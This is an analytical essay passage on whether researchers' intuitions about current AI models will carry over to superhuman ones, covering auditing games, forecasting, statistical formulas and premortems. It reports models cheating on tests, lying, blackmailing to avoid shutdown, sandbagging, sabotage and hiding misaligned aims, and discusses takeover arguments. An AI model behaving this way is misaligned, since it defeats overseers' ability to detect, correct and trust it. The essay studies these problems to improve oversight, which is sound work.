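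Another participant described a situation in which small steps would stop helping. If AI systems with bad aims could reliably hide them above capability level *X*, but could take over only at a much higher level *Y*, researchers could study dishonest systems only below *X*, where they lie badly. Their methods would still have to work all the way up to *Y*. Between the two levels, each new model would behave well, as forecast, but this would not be evidence that its aims were good. Barak thinks such a gap is unlikely because dishonesty, like other skills, should develop gradually. But gradual development only means that some dishonest systems will get caught, and people may not notice when they have stopped catching the rest.

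In *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts from 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, who made the forecasts about MATH and MMLU, argues that AI systems have changed in kind as they have grown and should be expected to do so again. He also argues that empirical findings often hold across such changes. Some findings about language models have held. For instance, the models' abilities are still uneven, so someone who learned to expect this in 2023 is still right to expect it. But no model so far has had a reason to hide its unevenness, so this example is little evidence that findings about a system's aims, which it might have reason to hide, will also hold.

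### Leike and Hubinger on the same evidence

Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, both researchers at Anthropic, have drawn different conclusions from largely the same models. Leike has long favoured a step-by-step approach. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours that alignment had become a problem "we can actually iterate on", partly because evaluating work is often easier than producing it.

His confidence wavered in early 2025, when models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on programming tests, lying and, in staged scenarios, blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. He wrote a worried internal memo that he admits in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) "didn't age well". Anthropic measures alignment by having an AI agent try to lure a model into misbehaving and another model judge the results. On this measure, the models it released in September and November 2025 were much better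 aligned than those from May. Fairly simple training had reduced one kind of misbehaviour to almost nothing.

In this episode, an experienced researcher made a judgement about the next models and found out within a year that he had been too pessimistic. Such feedback is valuable, but Leike calls the measure very imperfect, and he was describing his own company's work. The feedback also concerns only the next generation of models. He writes that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust.

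Leike proposes to avoid this problem by reducing what people have to judge. He argues that they don't need to align a superintelligence themselves, only to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do the rest. People could still follow such a model's work, since alignment research is their own field. If this plan works, researchers won't need intuitions about superhuman systems, but their intuition about whether the model deserves that trust will have to be right.

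Hubinger had set out his doubts two months earlier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He agrees that current models are mostly well aligned. His point is that they haven't yet presented the problems that made people expect alignment to be hard. At the start of 2024 he had given probabilities for three ways in which training might produce a catastrophically misaligned model, and he now checked them:

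| How misalignment might arise | His estimate in early 2024 | The position in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text makes a model misaligned | 5–10% | It hadn't happened, and he lowered his estimate to 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a bad persona (a character the model adopts) | 10–15% | It had happened, but in forms that were easy to detect |
| Long training on goals in the outside world produces an agent with its own aims | 20–25% | Developers had done little training of this kind |

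The misaligned personas that researchers had seen were easy to detect because they wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning or did something blatant, such as blackmail. Hubinger suspects that these personas come largely from stories about evil robots. A more capable model might instead imitate its best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave, and that persona could be much better at hiding. The absence of obvious scheming is fairly reassuring in a weak model, but it would then become less reassuring as models improved.

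Leike and Hubinger agree that current methods will stop working once people can't understand what a model is doing, and both want AI to help with the research. They differ mainly on how much the successes so far count. Leike takes them as a sign that researchers can keep adapting their methods as models improve. Hubinger thinks success at removing faults that people can see is weak evidence about faults that they can't. Hubinger's argument seems stronger on this narrow point, because Leike's measurements don't cover faults that the judging model would miss. But Leike has a record of changing his mind in response to results, which is what one would hope to see if people can learn from one generation of models to the next.

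### Right four times out of five

Some arithmetic makes the disagreement about small steps clearer. Suppose a researcher judges, for each new generation of models, whether the existing safety methods will still work, and she is right 80% of the time. If her errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that she is right about all of the next five generations is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Correcting errors can change this greatly. Let *c* be the chance that somebody notices a wrong judgement and repairs the damage before the next generation. Each step then ends well with probability 0.8 + 0.2*c*. The final column of the table assumes that the fifth generation is too powerful for anyone to correct an error about it.

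| Chance of correcting an error | All five steps end well, if every error is correctable | All five steps end well, if the last error is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 59% | 52% |
| 90% | 90% | 74% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% |

If every error gets corrected, it hardly matters how often she is wrong. But if an error on the last step can't be corrected, her overall chance of success can't be higher than her accuracy on that step, however well earlier errors are corrected. The earlier steps could teach her enough that she is right more than 80% of the time by the end. Or good behaviour could mean something different on the last step than it did before, in which case 80% is too high. Barak hopes for the first, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the second.

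Smaller steps help only by giving people more opportunities to notice errors and fix them. If developers split each generation into four smaller releases, and she is right about each release 94.6% of the time, her chance of being right about all 20 is still 33%. Yudkowsky made a similar point in reply to Barak. He worries about the gap between failures people can learn from and the point where "failure kills the observer", and he argued that moving continuously from one to the other doesn't remove the need to generalise.

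The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If all five judgements rest on one belief, such as that a model's written reasoning shows its real intentions, they may all be right or all wrong, and the chance that all five are right could be as high as 80%. But a shared mistake is much harder to correct, because the people checking the work may share it too. A reader of Leike's post raised this problem for automated research. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes. Closely related models might all make the same subtle mistake, with no independent researcher to catch it.

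### Doubts about superintelligence itself

Narayanan and Kapoor would question whether there is a final step like the one in this example. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and propose treating AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet. In their view, AI's effects depend on people finding uses for it and organisations adopting it, which takes decades. AlphaZero learned to play chess in hours because losing a game does no harm, while self-driving cars needed more than 20 years of development because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe enough to allow the next. They expect people to stay in control throughout, with controlling AI becoming a growing part of people's jobs.

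If this is right, experience with current systems should stay useful for longer, because people would get feedback from each stage before the next began. Barak's position is similar in one respect, since he expects different skills to pass human level at different times, so AI would not become superhuman at a single moment.

Vague boundaries don't refute the argument against transfer, which requires only a system that could gain from misbehaving and that people couldn't stop. Such a system might still be poor at many things. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the risks come mainly from deployment, which society can slow down. But the breaches Anthropic disclosed happened during evaluations, before anyone had decided to use its models for that kind of work.

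Their essay also gives little reason to think practitioners can predict the more distant future. They write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They don't claim to know what comes after the world they describe. An engineer in 1780 who knew a great deal about steam engines would have been no better than anyone else at foreseeing the computer.

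### Whether theorists are any better placed

The conditions that rule out skilled intuition in practitioners also rule it out in their critics. Yudkowsky has had no more feedback about superhuman systems than an engineer at OpenAI has, so if long practice doesn't make the engineer an expert on them, long reflection doesn't make him one either. Barak calls the division into before and after "anti empirical" because it seems to him that no result from current systems could change its defenders' minds. Mechanize, an AI company with an obvious interest in the question, complains in a piece copied to LessWrong as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that its critics have no standard argument for it to answer.

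This objection is correct about expertise, but it affects some claims more than others. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that current models' good behaviour doesn't show that a superhuman system would be safe, and also that such a system would by default escape human control. The lack of feedback doesn't undermine the first claim, which requires no intuition about superhuman systems, only a reason to think that good behaviour might mean something different in them. The second claim requires some knowledge of such a system, and the lack of feedback does nothing to support it.

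Stuart Armstrong, who had shown that experts' predicted dates for human-level AI were unreliable, replied on the theorists' behalf that some conclusions about AI depend much more on arguments than on expertise. His example was the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. Armstrong drew a comparison with the iPhone: people failed to predict when such a device would arrive, but the ordinary laws of economics applied to it once it did.

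Armstrong is right that a reader can follow an argument without trusting the person making it. The comparison with the iPhone is less helpful, because economists had seen thousands of products compete before the iPhone appeared, while nobody has watched thousands of goal-directed AI systems compete for resources.

An argument therefore needs some other check. Anyone can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but people usually disagree about the premises. A Lawfare review of the book identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares perhaps can't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. Someone 80% confident of their answer to each would be only 51% confident of all three, if the answers were independent. A theorist's errors accumulate as a practitioner's do,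 but no new model arrives between one premise and the next to expose a mistake. The true risk could still be higher than 51%, since a conclusion can be true even when one argument for it fails.

Theorists can get some feedback if their arguments also have implications for existing systems. In early 2023 Hubinger and his co-authors argued that training a model purely to predict text should produce a predictor rather than an agent with its own aims, and he thinks the argument has held up as models have grown. Shapira, by contrast, had expected that even an AI told to make a cup of coffee would be hard to keep from pursuing the task to extremes, but Claude Code made him doubt it. Neither result settles anything about superhuman systems, but each should change how much one trusts the reasoning behind the original prediction. Byrnes's argument is harder to check this way because he expects a different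 kind of AI, so the behavior of language models can't count for or against it.

Steinhardt gives thought experiments a more modest role. In *More Is Different for AI*, he describes them as a third reference point for thinking about future systems, alongside current systems and humans, and considers all three flawed. In *ML systems will have weird failure modes*, Steinhardt (2022) works through one thought experiment in detail and argues that taking them seriously often reveals future risks. Researchers can use thought experiments in this way to decide what to look for, then check whether it is there.

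Some premises can't be tested until it is too late. In the discussion of Barak's post, a defender of the book's position tried to explain why a system that could confidently take over would be in a completely different situation from one that couldn't. He thought it obvious that the stronger system would have an incentive to defect, while the weaker one mostly wouldn't. But he admitted that he had little more to offer, and that the two sides seemed to have "a brute difference in intuition".

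## Ways to give researchers better feedback

Researchers can't practise on a superhuman system, but they could learn more from current ones than they usually do, and some of the feedback they miss is easy to collect. For instance, the researcher who called a new model trustworthy could have written down what she expected it to do before she tried it.

### Forecasts written before the result

Researchers get clearer feedback when they write down their forecasts. A written forecast keeps them from later remembering a vague hunch as a correct prediction, and if they attach a probability, they can check whether their confidence was justified.

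In *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2023) made a game of this. He had the impression that most people who speak confidently about the limits of language models don't know what current ones can do. Players read 28 questions, from naming the capital of France to finding the best move in tic-tac-toe, and enter the probability that GPT-4 got each one right. If *p* is the probability a player gave to what actually happened, the player's loss on that question is:

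Loss = −ln(*p*)

Log loss penalizes confident wrong answers much more heavily than the Brier score does. Someone who answers 50% every time loses 0.69 per question, while someone who is 99.9% sure and wrong loses 6.9. A person who always claims 99.9% certainty therefore has to be right about 90% of the time to match one who always says 50%.

At the end of the game, Carlini shows players their calibration separately from their accuracy, and how they would have ranked if they had been better calibrated. One player was 99.9% sure on 13 questions and wrong on three of them, and those three mistakes caused 60% of the player's total loss. On the other 25 questions, the player's average loss was 0.55, lower than someone would get by always answering 50%. Separate feedback is useful here because it shows that the player knew a fair amount about GPT-4 and mainly needed to be less certain.

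The other players' average loss was worse than 0.69 on 26 of the 28 questions. A few overconfident players can produce such an average even if most players do well. For example, if four players lose 0.1 each and a fifth loses 6.9, the average is 1.46. Carlini also invites people to send him questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses, so his own questions may be harder to predict than ordinary requests. The results don't show whether playing makes anyone better calibrated. Carlini warns that current models probably behave very differently from GPT-4 at its launch.

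Researchers can do the same with their own experiments. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions for six new experiments at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Before each experiment, three or four researchers, including the one who would run it, predicted the answers to its main questions. On average, 39.8% of their answers were fully correct, 27.6% partly correct and 32.6% wrong. Ten AI models did about as well. The questions had no fixed list of options, so these figures can't be compared with a score for guessing, and the grades don't reflect how confident anyone was.

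The team could still use its predictions to interpret unexpected results. If about a third of researchers' expectations are wrong anyway, an unexpected result is weak evidence that an experiment has gone wrong, though researchers often treat it as a sign of a mistake.

Writing a forecast down doesn't make the outcome arrive any sooner, though, and somebody still has to decide whether the forecast came true.

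### Flaws that somebody planted

A researcher who looks for faults in a model and finds none doesn't learn whether she missed any. An auditing game solves this by using a model with a known fault. One team trains the model to have the fault, and people who don't know what it is try to find it.

For its 2025 game, Anthropic used a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the hidden aim.

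Later exercises also included honest models or projects, so people could also err by being too suspicious. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to pick out models that deliberately underperformed on tests. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's usual pre-release checks would catch models trained to sabotage the company. Shenoy and colleagues planted flaws in research projects instead of models, and asked people to tell the sabotaged projects from honest ones.

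| Exercise | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 game | Four teams | Three found the hidden aim |
| Taylor and colleagues | One team of three or four people | 1 of 5 models classified correctly, then 2 of 5 with more time and methods |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One researcher with an automated agent, in two hours | 5 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Shenoy and colleagues | 25 people, up to 90 minutes per project | AUC of 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing |

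The Anthropic researcher's perfect score is encouraging for experienced judgement, because he does the same job before real releases and someone who tossed a coin for each model would get all five right only about 3% of the time. The automated agent on its own found only one of the three saboteurs. The other two didn't show up in its summary or average scores, but he caught them by reading individual conversations. However, Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, and they didn't test models that behave well when they recognise an audit. The result therefore shows that one experienced person can catch a model that makes little effort to hide.

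Shenoy and colleagues came closest to supplying the feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for, because they told auditors after each audit whether the project had been sabotaged. However, the 25 auditors completed only 104 audits, or about four each, which is as much practice as a weather forecaster gets in a week. Their median estimate of the chance of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged projects and 40% for honest ones. The 95% interval for their AUC ran from 0.37 to 0.77. This range includes 0.5, the score expected from chance, so they may have been guessing. They also had help from AI models and could rerun the experiments. Shenoy and colleagues think people with more experience of safety research might do much better.

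These games can also teach people to be too suspicious. Half of the projects were supposed to contain sabotage, and the auditors knew this. If they had raised the alarm whenever they put the chance of sabotage at 54% or more, they would have flagged 51% of the sabotaged projects and 31% of the honest ones. If only one real project in 100 were sabotaged, the share of alarms that were correct would be:

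(0.01 × 0.51) ÷ (0.01 × 0.51 + 0.99 × 0.31) ≈ 1.6%

If a researcher learned from the game how suspicious to be before raising an alarm, about 98% of her alarms in ordinary work would be false. She would need separate evidence of how common the fault is outside the game.

More practice would require many more planted flaws, since a person can't replay a game after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. They built the collection to test automated investigators, which can start each attempt with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an earlier agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. People could practise on such a collection too, but they would run out of new kinds of behaviour after 14.

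The main objection to this practice is that planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites research showing that findings from deliberately flawed models depend strongly and unpredictably on how the models were trained, and evidence that training on a narrow subject leaves readable traces in a model's internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues' results support the concern. Their investigator succeeded 51% of the time on average against models trained in one way, but only 22% against models trained in another way to have the same behaviours.

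A researcher who does well at such games may therefore have learned to recognise signs of planting. If a fault develops during ordinary training without those signs, that skill won't help her find it. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their models are easier to audit than naturally flawed ones would be. But Taylor and colleagues point out that deliberate training may produce models that are harder to catch than those whose faults arise by accident. Until we know which is true, we can't tell whether to adjust people's scores up or down.

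Known faults that arose naturally would make a better comparison. Anthropic reports that another of its agents brought out behaviours nobody had planted, including the "spiritual bliss" state that Claude 4 models can drift into in long conversations. The company's report on those models describes the same behaviours, so researchers can check their answers against it. But anyone who has already read the report can't be tested on these behaviours, and a collection of known faults leaves out any that everyone has missed.

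### Predicting a new model from the old one

A more direct test of transferable intuition would ask people who know one model well to predict the behavior of a successor they have never tried. If anyone has published such a test, it is not well known. Carlini's players made predictions about an existing model that many of them had probably used. Steinhardt and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel mostly predicted future models' overall benchmark scores, which a person can extrapolate from a chart without talking to a model.

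A company could run the test before its next release. It could give, say, 200 tasks and the old model's results on them to employees who have used that model for months. The employees would write down the probability that the new model will succeed at each task before the company runs the new model on the tasks. The same method would work for behaviour, such as whether the new model will give in when a user wrongly insists that it has made a mistake.

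Scoring needs care because a person can look very accurate without knowing anything about the new model. Suppose the old model succeeds at 120 of 200 tasks, and the new one succeeds at those and 40 more. Someone who predicts that nothing will change is right on 160 tasks, or 80%. Skill would show mainly on the 80 tasks that the old model failed, where participants have to predict which ones the new model can do. Someone who guesses at random gets about 40 of these 80 right. A score of 48 would suggest some skill, but a guesser would do at least that well about one time in 20, so the company would need several participants or several hundred tasks.

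A test of the employees' intuition would also need a comparison group of people who see the old model's results but have little experience with language models. If this group predicts the new model's results as well as the employees do, the employees' months of practice haven't given them any useful intuition about that model.

Such a test would give researchers clear feedback within days of the new model's release. Each release would provide only one test of how well intuition carries over, but success would still show that some cues people learned from one generation kept their meaning in the next.

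### Why simple formulas win on weak cues

Sometimes the best way to improve a judgement is to use a formula for part of it. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared clinicians' judgements with the results of formulas or other mechanical rules. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the clinicians in eight, while 65 showed no difference. The formulas were clearly more accurate at tasks such as diagnosing throat infections and predicting who would leave a job.

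Kahneman and Klein think that people will generally find a simple, reliable cue if they get enough practice and quick feedback. Formulas do better when cues are weak. Statistical analysis can detect a slight pattern across hundreds of cases, and a formula then applies it consistently, while people give different answers when they see the same case twice.

An experiment from 1970 shows how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge, from personality tests, whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He worked out how much weight each clinician seemed to give to each of the test's 11 scales, and turned each clinician's weights into a formula. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas used no extra information, but they applied the same weights to every patient.

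A simple model explains the result. If a person's departures from her own rule are random, then:

Correlation of her judgements with outcomes = correlation of her rule with outcomes × her consistency

Here consistency means the correlation between her judgements and her own rule. If the rule correlates with outcomes at 0.4 and her consistency is 0.7, her judgements will correlate with outcomes at 0.28. She could raise that to 0.4 by following her own rule every time, without learning anything new.

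The researcher in the example could list the signs she relies on, such as whether the model admits mistakes, score several hundred conversations for each one, and add up the scores with fixed weights. She would then treat two models the same way, whatever her mood. But any error in her rule would carry over to the formula. If every new model admits mistakes because users like that, she would consistently give models credit for a meaningless sign.

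A formula seems well suited to predicting which research idea will work, since specialists did no better than chance in the 2025 study of published ideas, and a weighted combination of facts beat the average researcher in ArchitectureIQ. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas with known results on language-processing benchmarks and trained a small language model on most of them. On the remaining pairs, the model chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had not been trained on the pairs.

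An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea when the pair was shown in both orders. Guessing separately each time would score 25%, and guessing once and keeping the same answer would score 50%. The trained model did well compared with either score. Goldberg's formulas won only because they were consistent, but this model was also trained on the results of thousands of comparisons.

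Kahneman and Klein also list conditions for using a formula: the right variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases, enough benefit to justify its cost, and a low chance that changing circumstances will make it obsolete. The last is the hardest to meet in AI research. Mule and colleagues drew their training and test ideas from the same years, so the 77.1% doesn't show how well the model predicts later research. When they tried the model on 705 pairs from 2024 onwards in other fields, such as speech synthesis, its score fell to 45.7%, almost the same as GPT-5's. Either the later dates or the different fields could have caused the drop.

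Most of the trained models also favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs, and one version's explanations cited recency even when the description contained no date. Newer ideas often are better, so recency is a valid cue in old data, but it would be little help to a researcher choosing between two equally new ideas.

A research group could still use such a model to decide which of 100 ideas to try first, provided it sometimes tested the ideas the model rejected, to find the model's mistakes. Kahneman and Klein recommend that people keep supervising any formula that replaces judgement, but warn that people tend to become less vigilant once the formula is in use. Decisions about releasing new AI systems provide much less feedback, because there have been few major releases and there is no agreed measure of whether each one was safe.

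### A premortem before a release

Kahneman and Klein also recommend the premortem, which doesn't need past cases. A company about to release a model could run one in a few minutes:

1. The team describes its plan, including who will get the model and which tests it has passed.
2. Everyone imagines that it is six months later and the release has been a disaster.
3. Each person has two minutes to write down all the reasons why it failed.
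4. A facilitator goes around the table and collects reasons from everyone, starting with the leader.

The second step matters because people can think of more criticisms when they are told that an outcome is certain. Asking why a plan did go wrong, rather than whether it could, makes criticism the task and is less likely to invite reassurance. The method also counters organisations' tendency to suppress doubts as they commit to a plan. If the leader names a serious weakness first, a junior tester may find it easier to mention one.

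A premortem might have helped with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Some of OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the update, but none named sycophancy. If the company had asked them to imagine that the update had failed and explain why, somebody might have suggested that users had rewarded the model for agreeing with them. The team could then have tested for sycophancy before the release. This is hindsight, though, and the testers might just as well have written about tone.

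Kahneman and Klein give reasons to expect premortems to work, but report no trial of whether they improve decisions. A longer list of worries isn't necessarily more accurate, and a team that always finds ten reasons for failure may learn to ignore them. The team can get some feedback by turning each reason into a forecast, such as a 15% chance that the company will withdraw the model within three months because it flatters users. A premortem also can't reveal a failure that nobody in the room can imagine. Before 2025, most lists would probably have omitted emergent misalignment.

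None of these practices lets researchers observe outcomes from a broadly superhuman system. Researchers can't yet score forecasts about such a system, they have no similar cases to base a formula on, and a premortem could produce many reasons for disaster without showing which were right. Auditing games come closest, because their organisers can decide what kind of opponent people face. Shenoy and colleagues had a human expert stand in for an AI saboteur of about human ability, but a human couldn't do this for a superhuman saboteur.
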